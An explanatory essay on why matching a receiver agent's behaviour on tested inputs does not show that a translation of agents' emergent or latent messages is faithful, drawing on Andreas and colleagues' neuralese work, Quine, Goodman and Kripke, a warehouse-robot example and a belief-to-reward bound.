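# Why matching behaviour on tested inputs does not show that a translation of agents' messages is faithful

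## What is being translated, and what would make a translation faithful?

Software agents that share a task have to tell one another things such as where a car is, which picture to choose, or what they concluded. They often do this in English, but in some systems people can't read the messages, either because the agents developed a private code during training or because each message is a block of numbers copied from a neural network. A translator is a procedure or model that maps such a message to a sentence in a natural language, so that people can debug and supervise the agents.

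Someone who speaks both French and English can check a translation between them, but nobody speaks both English and a network's private code. Researchers therefore often test behaviour instead. They take a message that one agent (the sender) produced for another (the receiver), give the receiver the translation in its place, and check whether the receiver acts as before. How much this test shows depends on what we want a translation to get right.

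### Messages that people cannot read

The oldest kind is a code that two networks develop while they train together. In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) trained a sender to look at a photograph and emit six symbols from an alphabet of 64, and a receiver to use those symbols to pick the photograph out of ten. The experimenters did not assign meanings to the symbols. The receiver chose correctly about 70 to 80 per cent of the time, depending on how the experimenters picked the other nine photographs, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Each training run also seems to produce its own code. When Levy and colleagues translated the codes from different runs, the quality of the translation for a given image in one run was almost unrelated to its quality in another.

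Language models can build a shorthand on top of the English they already have. In *From Signals to Structure* (2026), two models play repeated rounds in which the sender may use only a few letters. In one sample output, the sender transmits "A B A" and notes that this string stands for a small red circle, but that the receiver can work out the real target, a small blue circle, by elimination. A dictionary that translates "A B A" as "small red circle" would therefore be correct but still mislead a reader about which circle the sender was referring to in that round.

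Compact text codes like this one can be efficient. In *When LLMs Develop Languages*, Pei, Huang and Wang (2026) had models write their own symbol tables and grammars, and kept the ones that led to correct answers in few tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). The models then generated three to six times fewer tokens than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, at similar accuracy. Such codes can also look more readable than they are. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to invent a concise language for describing images. With descriptions of about ten characters, the receiver identified flags correctly 89 per cent of the time, against 79 per cent for plain English of the same length. A receiver that read the invented language as ordinary English scored 10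 to 15 points lower on the flags, and 30 to 40 points lower on computer-generated scenes of simple objects.

A latent message consists of a model's internal numbers instead of text. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes three main kinds. An embedding is the vector that represents a token as it enters the network. A hidden state is the vector that one layer outputs for one token. A key-value cache (KV cache) is the store of vectors, for every token and every layer, that a model uses to draw on earlier tokens. In the *HyLaT* system (Mou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), three copies of a one-billion-parameter model debated a question over two turns. In each turn, an agent contributed six vectors, which carried its reasoning, and a short answer in words, so a person following the debate could read the answers but not the reasoning. Accuracy averaged 57.8 per cent over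 eight question sets, against 58.4 for a version trained to write everything out, and the agents generated 72 tokens per question, compared with 505 for the written version.

By 2026 this was a working research technique and not much of an industrial habit. Liu's survey, which closed in July 2026, found eighteen works that fit its definition, and twelve of them assume the same model at both ends. That assumption makes life easy: as *KVMARK* (2026) explains, agents with the same architecture have caches of matching dimensions, so one agent's cache can slot directly into the next agent's attention layers. *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) goes further and links different models through their caches, but it also reports that deployed multi-agent systems still coordinate exclusively in natural language. (Whether receivers make real use of what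 a latent message contains is a separate question, which *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026) audits.)

### The translation problem

*Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) frames the problem in a way that fits all of these messages. Its running example is a driving game in which two cars that cannot see each other have to cross an intersection, exchanging vectors that they learned to use in training. The cars might report their exact coordinates at every step, or they might only announce when they enter and leave the intersection. Either strategy would avoid a crash, so an onlooker who sees only safe crossings cannot tell which one the cars are using.

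The set-up needs four quantities:

- $x_a$, the sender's state: what the sender observes when it speaks;
- $x_b$, the receiver's context: what the receiver has to go on besides the message;
- $z$, the message;
- $u$, the action that the receiver takes.

Context is best read broadly, as everything besides the message that affects how the receiver interprets it and acts. It can include the task as well as the view from the car. The sender's habits are a probability distribution $p(z \mid x_a)$, the chance of each message in each state. The receiver's habits are $p(u \mid z, x_b)$. Andreas and colleagues treat this pair of distributions as a language. The learned agents have one such language, people playing the same game have another, and the translator has to connect them.

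Ordinary machine translation learns from parallel text, meaning sentences paired with their translations, but no such text exists for the agents' messages. Putting a person in the agent's position and writing down what they say doesn't help much, since the person may choose to report something else entirely. However, the two languages are used in the same world. Andreas and colleagues recorded close to 400 driving games between pairs of crowd workers, with more than 2,000 messages, and matched human phrases to the agents' vectors through the situations in which each occurred. Levy and colleagues later classed this as learning from paired data, which conflicts with Andreas and colleagues' own account. The disagreement may be partly over words, since shared situations do link the two kinds of message but don't guarantee that two messages from the same situation mean the same thing.

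The same idea works between human languages. In *Emergent Translation in Multi-Agent Communication*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents that spoke different languages, such as English and German. The agents learned to translate by describing pictures to each other, even though no training picture had captions in both languages.

### Belief and behaviour

To use a shared world to anchor the translation, we have to decide which part of a message's effect counts as its meaning. Andreas and colleagues describe two candidates.

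On the belief-based view, the meaning of a message is what it tells the receiver about the sender's state. Formally it is the distribution $p(x_a \mid z, x_b)$, which follows from the sender's habits by Bayes' rule:

$$p(x_a \mid z, x_b) = \frac{p(z \mid x_a)\, p(x_a, x_b)}{\sum_{x_a'} p(z \mid x_a')\, p(x_a', x_b)}$$

The distribution weights each state the sender might be in by how likely that state is given what the receiver can see, multiplied by how often the sender would send $z$ in that state. This is an analyst's reconstruction. Andreas and colleagues grant that neither people nor the networks in their study compute such a distribution explicitly, and rely on earlier findings that both can behave roughly as though they did.

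On the behaviour-based view, the meaning of a message is what it gets the receiver to do, $p(u \mid z, x_b)$.

The two views can recommend opposite translations, and Andreas and colleagues have a small example that shows it. There are three shapes. One language has a separate name for each. The other has only two words, "few" and "many", for shapes with few sides and shapes with many. The sender learns which shape is the target and sends one message, and the receiver must then pull a lever marked "large" or "small" according to the target's size. Speakers of the first language can always win. Speakers of the second can win at most two times in three. For that to hold, and for "few" to be a safe signal for the large lever, the shapes have to be arranged like this:

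| Target | First language | Second language | Correct lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hexagon | "hexagon" | "many" | large |
| The other many-sided shape | its own name | "many" | small |
| The few-sided shape | its own name | "few" | large |

Suppose "hexagon" has to be translated into the second language, and the three shapes are equally likely. A receiver who hears "many" gives the hexagon a probability of one half, which is vague but true. It has no way to choose between the levers, and either choice will be wrong for one of the two many-sided shapes. A receiver who hears "few" pulls the large lever every time, just as it would if it had heard and understood "hexagon". But it is certain that the target has few sides, so it gives the hexagon a probability of zero.

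So the best translation is "few" on the behaviour-based view and "many" on the belief-based view. If the only aim is to let people and machines play well together, "few" is the better choice. Andreas and colleagues wanted people to form true beliefs about what the agents were doing, so they scored each candidate translation by how closely the beliefs it induces match those induced by the original message. They proved that, in idealised games, a good score limits the loss in reward.

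### The standard behavioural check

Whichever view a translator is built on, the usual test of it looks at behaviour. In outline:

1. Choose a set of situations, each with a sender state, a receiver context and the message that the sender produces there.
2. Let the receiver act on the original message, and record its action or the reward.
3. Translate the message, and deliver the translation in its place.
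4. Let the receiver act again in the same context.
5. Compare the actions, or compare average reward or success across the whole set.

The third step is difficult because the receiver has to be able to read the translation. Unlike a language model, a network that uses only its private code can't read English, so experimenters either translate the sentence back into the code or use a different receiver. To test translations into English, Andreas and colleagues used a statistical model of a human listener, which agreed with people's judgements 83 per cent of the time on a colour-naming game and 77 per cent on the other two games. When a test with a substitute receiver fails, the cause may be the substitute rather than the translation.

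Levy and colleagues scored their English translations against human captions of the same photographs and left testing them with the receiver to future work. A caption describes the picture, but a message's six symbols may convey much less than the picture contains, or something no caption writer would mention. One of the translations ended with "and a mouse", though the photograph had no mouse.

What does the check measure when researchers do run it? Write $T$ for the tested situations, $s$ for the translation of $z$, and $u_z$ and $u_s$ for what the receiver does after the one and after the other. The reward version of the check estimates

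$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{T}\big[\, r(x_a, x_b, u_z) - r(x_a, x_b, u_s) \,\big]$$

and passes the translation when $\Delta$ is close to zero. That is a weaker result than it may sound. Different actions can earn the same reward, and a loss in some situations can cancel a gain in others, so comparing actions case by case is stricter than comparing averages. Even the strict version compares only $p(u \mid z, x_b)$ with $p(u \mid s, x_b)$, for one receiver, in the situations in $T$. The belief $p(x_a \mid z, x_b)$ appears nowhere in it. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) makes the corresponding point about latent messages: accuracy on the final task cannot say what the channel transmits.

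The driving game gives some idea of how large the gap can be. Andreas and colleagues replayed recorded human games, translated the human's messages into the agents' code, and let a learned agent drive the other car. Their belief-based translator led to success in 67 per cent of games. A cruder translator, which picks the most probable message given the original, also reached 67 per cent, and random translation reached 64. They also tested belief directly by asking the learned agent which of two states the human had been in. The belief-based translator scored 61 per cent and random translation 50. The cruder translator scored 45, worse than guessing, although it had succeeded in as many games as the belief-based one. Average reward differed somewhat between the translators (1.54 for belief-based, 1.49 for the cruder one and 1.35 for random, against 1.93 for two agents using their own code).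 The test set held only 100 games, so small differences in any of these numbers are weak evidence.

### Faithfulness over a stated range

Andreas and colleagues require more of a translation than success in the game: two messages have the same meaning only if they induce the same belief in all the contexts in which they occur. That gives a usable definition of faithfulness once "all the contexts" has some limits. Let $C$ be a stated range of contexts. A translation $s$ of a message $z$ is faithful over $C$ if it says what $z$ conveys in every context in $C$ where $z$ can occur, that is, if

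$$p(x_a \mid s, x_b) \approx p(x_a \mid z, x_b) \quad \text{for every such } x_b \text{ in } C,$$

with some tolerance agreed in advance for "approximately equal".

A claim that a translation is faithful has to specify the range of contexts it covers. "The other car is about to enter the junction" might be a perfect translation of some vector on an empty road but a poor one in heavy traffic, where the sender uses the same vector to ask for room. The translation also has to be right in every context within that range. An error in a context that comes up once in a thousand games hardly changes an average, but it still makes the translation unfaithful over any range that includes that context.

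One also has to decide how finely to describe $x_a$. This was easy with the shapes, but with a latent message the sender's state could in principle be everything the model has read and computed, which is too much for any sentence to hold. Liu puts the most that a single token can carry at 15 to 17 bits, and the raw capacity of one hidden state at more than 40,000 bits. Raw capacity is only an upper bound and a poor guide to how much a message conveys, but the gap is large enough that a translator of latent messages has to choose which features of the sender's state to report, and faithfulness then concerns those features. Leaving something out is also a different fault from saying something false. "Many" leaves out which many-sided shape the target is, though the second language has no better word, whereas "few" is false of a hexagon.

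Suppose a receiver's actions depend on the message only through its belief about the sender's state. If a translation induces exactly the same belief as the original in some context, the receiver has no reason to act differently there, so a faithful translation will pass the behavioural check anywhere in its range. But passing the check shows that a translation is faithful only if no false belief could have produced the same action in the tested situations, and whatever held in those situations also holds in the rest of the range.

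## Why does agreement in the tested situations leave the meaning open?

Each behavioural test covers one context. Unless the tests together cover every context in the stated range, the claim that a translation is faithful in the untested contexts needs other support.

### The argument, with a count

Take one message $z$ and a stated range of contexts $C$.

1. If $z$ has a definite meaning for the receiver, that meaning settles how the receiver responds in each context in $C$. So $z$ comes with a response rule $f_z$, which assigns an action to every context.
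2. A translation $s$ comes with a rule of its own, $f_s$: what the receiver does in each context when it gets $s$ instead of $z$.
3. A perfect score on the behavioural check establishes that $f_s(c) = f_z(c)$ for every tested context $c$.
4. If $C$ contains even one untested context, some rules match $f_z$ in all the tested contexts and depart from it elsewhere.
5. The check gives all of these rules the same perfect score, so it can't show whether $f_s$ is $f_z$ or one of the others.

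None of this depends on sloppy testing. The measurements may be free of noise and the agreement complete.

Suppose that five yes/no features of the context can affect the receiver's response, such as whether the receiver is carrying a load or whether its battery is low. That makes $2^5 = 32$ contexts. The receiver has two possible responses, and researchers have tested 20 of the contexts. In each of the other 12, either response is possible, so $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ rules for choosing a response fit every test.

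Each test halves the number of possible rules, so the twenty tests leave only about one in a million of the original $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion. But the remaining rules don't help predict the response in any untested context, because exactly 2,048 of them give one response there and 2,048 give the other. Even after 31 tests, two rules remain, and they give different responses in the one untested context.

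With $k$ possible responses and $N$ contexts, $n$ of them tested, $k^{N-n}$ rules fit the test results. A third response would raise the number of rules from 4,096 to 531,441. Adding features increases it much faster. Twenty yes/no features give over a million contexts, and 20,000 tests would leave about 98 per cent of them untested.

The count assumes that the receiver always responds the same way in the same context. It also treats all 4,096 rules as candidates, although most are arbitrary and nobody would propose them. Someone who knows more about the agents may have good reasons for ruling many of them out, but those reasons are assumptions about the agents and have to come from outside the tests. The count is also too low in one respect, because it counts patterns of response, and two different beliefs can produce the same pattern in all 32 contexts.

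### A warehouse

Suppose a patrol robot in a warehouse watches the aisles and sends latent messages to a delivery robot. The delivery robot is about to turn into aisle 3 when it receives the vector $z$, and it takes another aisle instead. A translator translates $z$ as "aisle 3 is blocked". A rival translation is "a person is in aisle 3".

The engineers run 200 tests in which the patrol robot sends $z$, plus some in which the aisle is empty and it sends nothing. The floor is tidy during testing, and only workers picking stock block the aisles. So whenever the patrol robot sends $z$, there is a person in aisle 3 and the aisle is blocked. The delivery robot can read English as well as vectors, and it detours whether it receives $z$, "aisle 3 is blocked" or "a person is in aisle 3", so both translations score 200 out of 200.

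| What is in aisle 3 | "Aisle 3 is blocked" | "A person is in aisle 3" | Occurred in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | false | false | yes |
| A worker, with no room to pass | true | true | yes |
| Fallen boxes and no worker | true | false | no |
| A worker in a side bay, with room to pass | false | true | no |

A year later the warehouse buys delivery robots with padded bumpers. They may push obstacles aside, since most obstacles are empty boxes, but they must stop for people. They cannot read the old vectors, so they get the translations. Now suppose that $z$ meant "a person is in aisle 3" all along. All 200 test results are still correct, but a new robot that receives "aisle 3 is blocked" turns into the aisle and pushes. A supervisor who read the same sentence in the log would have approved the push.

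The opposite mistake does less harm. If $z$ meant "aisle 3 is blocked" and the engineers had chosen "a person is in aisle 3", the new robot would stop and wait for a person to leave when only boxes were there. This difference in harm is a reason to prefer the cautious translation when in doubt, but it isn't evidence about which translation is true.

### Three sources of false agreement

Two things went wrong in the warehouse, and a third could easily have gone wrong as well.

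One reason is that the features were correlated, because people and blocked aisles always came together in the tests. A test of belief would therefore fail to separate the two translations, just as a test of behaviour does. If the engineers had used their records to work out the probability of a person given $z$, they would have got 1, and they would have got the same for a blocked aisle. Analysing the same 200 tests more closely won't help. The engineers need a new situation, such as boxes with nobody near them.

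Quine (1960) gives a similar example with coins in *Word and Object*. An American nickel of the time had an Indian's head on one side and a buffalo on the other, so "Indian nickel" and "buffalo nickel" picked out the same coins. If someone forged a coin with the Indian's head on the front and a different design on the back, a novice might decide that there are two kinds of Indian nickel, while an expert would call the coin a fake. Quine's novice never sees the forgery, but the two phrases still differ in meaning for the novice, in Quine's behavioural sense, because of how the novice would respond to it. Similarly, there may already be a fact about what the patrol robot would send if it saw only boxes, whether or not anyone ever drops any.

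The second problem is that different beliefs led to the same action. The old delivery robot could only go round an obstacle, whether it was a person or a pile of boxes. Suppose the engineers do add a test with boxes and no worker, and the patrol robot sends $z$ there too. In that test "a person is in aisle 3" is false, but the delivery robot that receives it forms a false belief and detours, exactly as it does after $z$, so the translation passes. (In the example with three shapes, "few" got the right lever pulled in the same way.) A new situation won't help unless the different beliefs would lead the receiver to act differently in it, or the engineers can find out what the receiver believes in some other way.

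Finally, the receiver may ignore the message. Suppose the delivery robot has its own camera and detours whenever it sees something in the way. It will detour after $z$ and after either translation, but also after "the battery is low" and after no message at all. Quine's linguist, who is learning an unknown language by asking its speakers yes/no questions, faces a similar problem. If the question is whether someone is away tracking a giraffe, a speaker may say yes all day, whatever is in view. To find out whether a particular sight prompts the answer, the linguist asks, presents the sight, asks again, and checks whether the answer changes. The engineers could likewise withhold $z$, or send a different message in its place, and see whether the robot still detours.

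A receiver that ignores the message is the extreme case of one in which different beliefs lead to the same action. Tests with the old delivery robot did rule out some translations, because it would not have detoured after "aisle 3 is clear". Tests with a robot that ignores the message and relies on its camera rule out none, so a perfect score with that robot is no evidence about $z$.

### Rabbits, emeralds and sums

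Philosophers studied similar problems well before anyone trained two networks to communicate with each other. Quine's version is the closest to translation. He imagines a linguist among people whose language has no known relatives and no interpreters. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess.

Quine pointed out that a linguist cannot work out what sentences mean just by listening. Suppose a language has sentences that mean "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". All three are true of a white rabbit, but people volunteer only one remark at a time, so the occasions for the three never overlap in the linguist's notes. To discover the overlap, the linguist has to ask "Gavagai?" in one situation after another. A log of messages between agents has the same defect, since it records only the message the sender chose each time, not the others that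 would have served equally well.

Up to this point, the linguist could resolve any doubts with more ordinary fieldwork. Quine then supposes that the linguist has matched "Gavagai" with "Rabbit" in every circumstance in which a speaker would agree or disagree. The word might still apply to brief temporal stages of rabbits, to undetached rabbit parts, or to the single scattered object made up of all rabbits. Pointing does not help, because anyone who points to a rabbit also points to a stage of one and a part of one. The linguist could ask whether this is the same gavagai as that one, but first has to translate "the same". The same answers indicate that gavagais are rabbits if the local expression means "are the same", and that they are rabbit stages if it means "are stages of the same animal". Quine concluded that manuals of translation could fit everything speakers say or would say and still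 contradict one another. He called this the indeterminacy of translation. Williams (2008), in *Gavagai again*, notes that switching between such schemes makes no significant difference to which sentences come out true.

Nelson Goodman gave an example about prediction in the 1950s. Call a thing "grue" if it is green and someone observes it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. Before that date, every emerald that anyone has examined is both green and grue. If a run of favourable cases were enough to support a generalisation, these emeralds would support "all emeralds are grue" as strongly as "all emeralds are green", although the two generalisations disagree about every emerald not observed before the date. It is easy to build a translation the same way. A translation in which a message means "aisle 3 is blocked" until the last test and "aisle 3 is clear"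 after that fits all 200 warehouse tests.

In a 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein, Saul Kripke turned a similar trick on what a person means by their own words. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, gives a short statement of it. Someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 now has to work out 68 + 57, and answers 125. A sceptic objects that the answer should be 5, because in the past this person used "+" to mean not plus but quus:

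$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x \text{ and } y \text{ are both less than } 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Every sum the person has ever done fits both functions. In a passage that Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, reproduces, Kripke's speaker admits to having had "only a finite number of examples instantiating this function". (Whether Wittgenstein himself held the view is another matter. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* records that Kripke presented it as Wittgenstein's argument as it had struck him.)

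Even if the person learned a procedure, such as counting, rather than a list of answers, the sceptic can ask what the person meant by "count". *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026), which compares engineers studying opaque algorithms with Quine's linguist, finds this regress in Wittgenstein, since a rule needs an interpretation before anyone can apply it, and the interpretation consists of more rules. Adding a gloss to a translation raises a similar difficulty. An engineer could expand "aisle 3 is blocked" to "aisle 3 is blocked by something, which may or may not be a person". This might help the reader, but whether the longer sentence fits $z$ still depends on contexts that nobody has tested.

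### Missing evidence, or nothing to find?

These examples support two complaints that are easy to confuse. The first is that the researchers lack the evidence that would establish what a message means. The second is that there is no fact about what the message means, so no evidence could establish it.

In the warehouse example, the meaning is open because evidence is missing. Knocking over some boxes and seeing what the patrol robot sends would supply it. Evidence is also missing in the example with 4,096 surviving rules, where twelve more tests would reduce them to one.

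Quine regarded the translation of the whole sentence "Gavagai" as "There's a rabbit" as a genuine hypothesis that might be wrong, since speakers of the two languages either would or would not agree to their respective sentences in roughly the same circumstances. But he held that there is no "objective matter to be right or wrong about" in choosing between "rabbit" and "rabbit stage" for the word inside the sentence. He also warned that a translation cannot lead to mishaps where it goes beyond what speakers' dispositions can settle, so the absence of mishaps there is not evidence that the translation is right.

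"Aisle 3 is blocked" is on the sentence side of that line, and mistranslating it could cause mishaps. Examples are not always easy to place. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* lists the rabbit's ears and the animal in a particular position among the rivals to "rabbit". Testing the word on a rabbit in a different position would rule out the position reading, and testing it on a rabbit behind a fence might rule out the ears. Those two rivals reflect gaps in the evidence, whereas no such test would rule out undetached rabbit parts.

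Kripke's sceptic goes further than Quine and claims that even an omniscient being would find nothing in the person's mind or behaviour that made it true that they meant plus. *Kripke’s Wittgenstein’s Skepticism about Rules and Meaning*, a 2024 chapter in Verheggen's collection, explains that on the standard reading, the talk of what anyone could know is just a vivid way of denying that there is a fact. By contrast, Hannah Ginsborg takes it to be a real argument about knowledge, modelled on Descartes' doubt about whether he is dreaming, and a step towards that denial. On the standard reading, the sceptic starts by granting us all the facts that could possibly be relevant. Engineers with 200 test results have far fewer facts, so they can't move from "our tests don't settle what $z$ means" to "nothing does", even if Kripke's argument is convincing in its own setting.

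There is also some reason to be less sure of the stronger thesis than of the weaker one, because Quine did not produce a complete pair of rival translation manuals. He explained that this would mean translating a whole language a second time, and he argued from the nature of the evidence instead. The weaker thesis needs only one example, such as two sentences that both fit a tidy floor.

### Would agreement in every situation be enough?

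Researchers could not realistically test every context in the range. If they did, and the translation matched the message in every one, could the translation still be wrong?

One answer is that a translation that matched behaviour in every possible context would have nothing left to get wrong, because the meaning of a message is its use. Quine imagined two people who would say the same things under every possible stimulation and yet mean different things, and he immediately added that a critic could dismiss this as a "distinction without a difference". Kripke's response to his sceptic is somewhat similar. According to a passage quoted in the lecture outline *Wittgenstein's Conventionalism and Its Kripke Interpretation*, a practice entitles us to say of one another that we mean addition by "+", and that practice continues because people do in fact agree in their answers. A supervisor might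 likewise say that, for practical purposes, a translation only needs to predict what the robots will do in every context that could arise.

How strong this is depends on what "every situation" includes. Suppose the receiver maximises its expected reward, and one sentence leads it to give a probability of 0.5 to there being a person in the aisle, while another leads it to 0.9. Suppose it can also take an action whose reward is 0.3 if a person is there and −0.7 if not. The expected reward is −0.2 after the first sentence and 0.2 after the second, so the receiver takes the action only after the second. The action is worth taking only when the probability is above 0.7, and different rewards would give a different threshold. Some threshold lies between any two different probabilities. So if the situations include a choice at every threshold for every fact about the sender's state, two sentences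 can lead this receiver to act the same in all of them only if they also lead it to the same beliefs about those facts. The old delivery robot faced almost none of these choices, because it could only drive on or go round.

Even that doesn't deal with a receiver that ignores messages, since its behaviour would match every sentence, including false ones, in every context. The use of a message includes both the situations in which the sender produces it and what the receiver does on getting it, so complete agreement is convincing only if it covers both. With that addition, the use view looks right about faithfulness, which requires only that the translation and the message indicate the same thing about the sender's state throughout the range. Complete agreement still wouldn't distinguish a person from a series of person stages, but that difference would never change a robot's or supervisor's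 decision.

One reason to look inside the agents is that matching behaviour can have different causes. A pocket calculator might add by carrying digits, while another might look up every answer in an enormous table. They agree on every sum that fits on the display. The difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants answers, but it may well matter to someone asking whether the machine is adding. Quine thought it would be inappropriate to look deep into a speaker's head even if it were feasible, because he was studying socially shared usage and not one person's peculiar wiring. It's not clear that his reason applies to a code used by only two robots, since they hardly form a society and their peculiar wiring may be just what an engineer wants to understand.

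Quine considered whether a bilingual person's nervous system could settle which translation is correct. He was willing to grant that a sentence and its translation correspond to a single neural condition in that person. But he replied that a second bilingual might be wired to translate differently while speaking each language in just the same way, so the two nervous systems would support incompatible translation manuals. This is a reason to doubt that inner states determine a single correct translation for everybody, but it is a weaker objection to someone who wants to know what is going on in one particular network.

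An advocate of meaning as use can accept a more practical reason to care about internal states, which is that nobody will test every context. If the part of the patrol robot's network that produces $z$ responds to people and not to boxes, that is evidence about what the robot will send in situations it has not yet met. But the engineers have to record the network in suitable situations. If they record it only when a worker is standing in the way, they still won't be able to tell whether that part responds to the person or to the blocked aisle.

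Internal differences can also affect later behaviour. Quine tied his behavioural notion of meaning to a particular speaker at a particular date because speakers change, and networks change when they are retrained. Two receivers that agree in every context today may give different answers after identical further training if they reach their answers by different means. Even complete agreement would therefore hold only for the agents as they were when tested.

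### Are the rivals too odd to matter?

A natural reaction is that no sensible person would consider grue emeralds or undetached rabbit parts, and perhaps the same good sense is enough for translation. A translator could choose the simplest sentence that fits the tests, or the one that uses concepts the agents are likely to share with us, and the other 4,095 rules would not matter.

There are good reasons to prefer the more plausible translation. Quine observed that linguists prefer to match a short native expression with "rabbit" and a long one with "rabbit part", and he did not object as long as nobody mistook the preference for a law of how people speak. He also advised being more suspicious of a translation the more absurd the beliefs it attributes to the speakers. Children do learn words like "rabbit", and *Word learning under infinite uncertainty* (2014) argues that learners can do this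 even with infinitely many candidate meanings, if they find some more plausible than others. It also works out how weak that ranking can be.

But when two candidates fit exactly the same situations, only the ranking decides between them, so the choice is only as good as the ranking. Goodman's example shows one difficulty with ranking by simplicity. "Green" seems simpler than "grue" to a person who already has the words "green" and "blue", but someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need to mention a date to define "green". A network comes with no English vocabulary, and a meaning that is simple in terms of its internal features might take a paragraph to express in English.

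It is also unsafe to assume that the agents share our concepts. Quine's linguist decides that "gavagai" means a whole enduring rabbit by assuming that the speakers are enough like us to have a short word for rabbits and none for rabbit stages. *Concept Alignment* (2024) treats Quine's argument as a challenge to the idea that taking part in a language game with someone is enough to give access to the concepts they have in mind. With people, we can at least support the assumption by pointing to similar bodies and upbringing. Even so, Quine mentions islanders who are said to call pelicans their half-brothers. They would therefore have a short sentence that is right for either a pelican or a half-brother, and presumably no equally short one for half-brothers alone. The patrol robot could easily have learned a similar category, covering only people and forklift trucks, if those were the two things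 it was penalised for hitting in training.

The objection works best against rivals that nobody was worried about. Suppose common sense rules out 99 per cent of the 4,096 rules. About 41 are left, and any two of them still disagree in at least one of the twelve untested contexts. The warehouse rival would surely be among them, since "A person is in aisle 3" is a short, ordinary sentence that doesn't mention dates or rabbit stages. If anything, people who build patrol robots have more reason to want a signal for a person in the way than for an obstruction in general, and an engineer who thought of that first might have picked it as the obvious translation.

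## What do translation scores guarantee outside the situations sampled?

When good sense isn't enough to choose between two translations, we might use a measurement, such as the belief-matching score of Andreas and colleagues, which comes with a guarantee about reward. But both the score and the guarantee depend heavily on how often each situation comes up.

### The belief-matching score

Take a message $z$ and a phrase $z'$ that might translate it. Write $\beta(z, x_b)$ for the belief about the sender's state that $z$ induces in context $x_b$. The score is

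$$q(z, z') = \sum_{x_a, x_b} p(x_a, x_b \mid z, z')\; D_{KL}\big(\beta(z, x_b) \,\|\, \beta(z', x_b)\big)$$

and a low score is good. The second factor is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D_{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \beta') = \sum_{x} \beta(x)\, \log \frac{\beta(x)}{\beta'(x)}$$

The sum runs over the sender's possible states $x$, and $\beta(x)$ and $\beta'(x)$ are the probabilities that the receiver gives to each state after the message and after the phrase, respectively. The divergence is zero when the two beliefs are identical, and it grows as the phrase gives less probability to the states that the message makes likely. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats. In the example with three shapes, "hexagon" makes the receiver certain of the hexagon and "many" gives it a probability of one half, so the divergence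 is $\log 2$, or about 0.69 nats. "Few" gives the hexagon a probability of zero, so the divergence is infinite, which is appropriate because a false phrase should score far worse than a vague one.

The first factor decides how much each situation counts:

$$p(x_a, x_b \mid z, z') \;\propto\; p(z' \mid x_a)\; p(z \mid x_a)\; p(x_a, x_b)$$

How much a situation counts towards a translation's score depends on how often a person would use the phrase $z'$ in it, how often the agent sends $z$ in it, and how often the situation arises. If any of the three is zero, the situation has no effect on the score.

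Andreas and colleagues estimated the score by drawing situations from the game. A situation that the game never produces therefore has no effect on the score, and a rare one may not be drawn. If a situation comes up on average once in a thousand draws, a sample of a thousand has a 37 per cent chance of missing it.

The score weights each situation by how often people use the phrase in it, which causes a less obvious problem that more sampling doesn't fix. Suppose the patrol robot in the warehouse sends $z$ whenever aisle 3 is blocked. During the day only workers block the aisle, at night only boxes do, and the delivery robot knows what time it is. The wrong translation "a person is in aisle 3" then gets a perfect score of zero, the same as "aisle 3 is blocked". During the day, the phrase and $z$ both make the receiver certain that a worker is there, so the divergence is zero. At night nobody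 is in the aisle, so people never use the phrase, and the night has no weight however many nights are sampled. The score therefore misses that the translation is false every time the robot sends $z$ at night.

The score is weighted this way because the belief a phrase induces is worked out from how people use it, which is impossible in contexts where they never use it. But people would often avoid a wrong phrase in some of the situations where the agent sends the message, so the weighting removes the cases that would expose the error. In the extreme, it removes every case. Nobody calls a hexagon "few", so every weight for that pair is zero and the average is undefined. Whoever programs the score has to make sure that such a phrase ranks last, not first.

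In practice the weights are unlikely to be exactly zero. Andreas and colleagues fitted a small network to transcripts of human games to predict which phrase a person would use, and such a network usually gives every phrase at least a little probability in every situation. The score in unfamiliar situations then depends on the network's predictions of what people would say there. The score also uses a simplified model of the agent. The agent's message depends on its memory of earlier steps as well as on what it currently observes, but the model leaves out the memory. If a car sends the same vector for two different reasons, depending on what happened three steps earlier, the score does not distinguish them.

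### From beliefs to reward

Proposition 1 in *Translating Neuralese* connects the score to reward. It assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the receiver always takes the action with the highest expected reward given its belief. If the score of the translation is at most $D$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward with the translation}] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}[\text{reward with the original}] - \sqrt{2D}$$

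The proof goes roughly as follows.

1. Let $\delta$ be the total variation distance between the two beliefs, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Pinsker's inequality says that $\delta \leq \sqrt{D_{KL}/2}$ in each context. By Jensen's inequality, the average of $\delta$ over contexts is then at most $\sqrt{D/2}$.
2. Take the action that the receiver would choose after the original message, and work out its expected reward using the translated belief instead. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, the answer changes by at most $\delta$.
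3. A receiver that gets the translation chooses the best action according to the translated belief. By that belief, its choice is at least as good as the action in step 2.
4. Work out the expected reward of this new action using the original belief. This changes the answer by at most another $\delta$.
5. The loss in each context is therefore at most $2\delta$, which averages to at most $2\sqrt{D/2} = \sqrt{2D}$.

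The result lets us infer reward from belief, but not belief from reward. A translation can have a terrible score and lose no reward, as "few" does. *Pragmatic Goal-Oriented Communications under Semantic-Effectiveness Channel Errors* (2024) defines separate measures for misinterpretation and task failure between devices with no common language, and notes that task performance can be optimal while misinterpretations remain.

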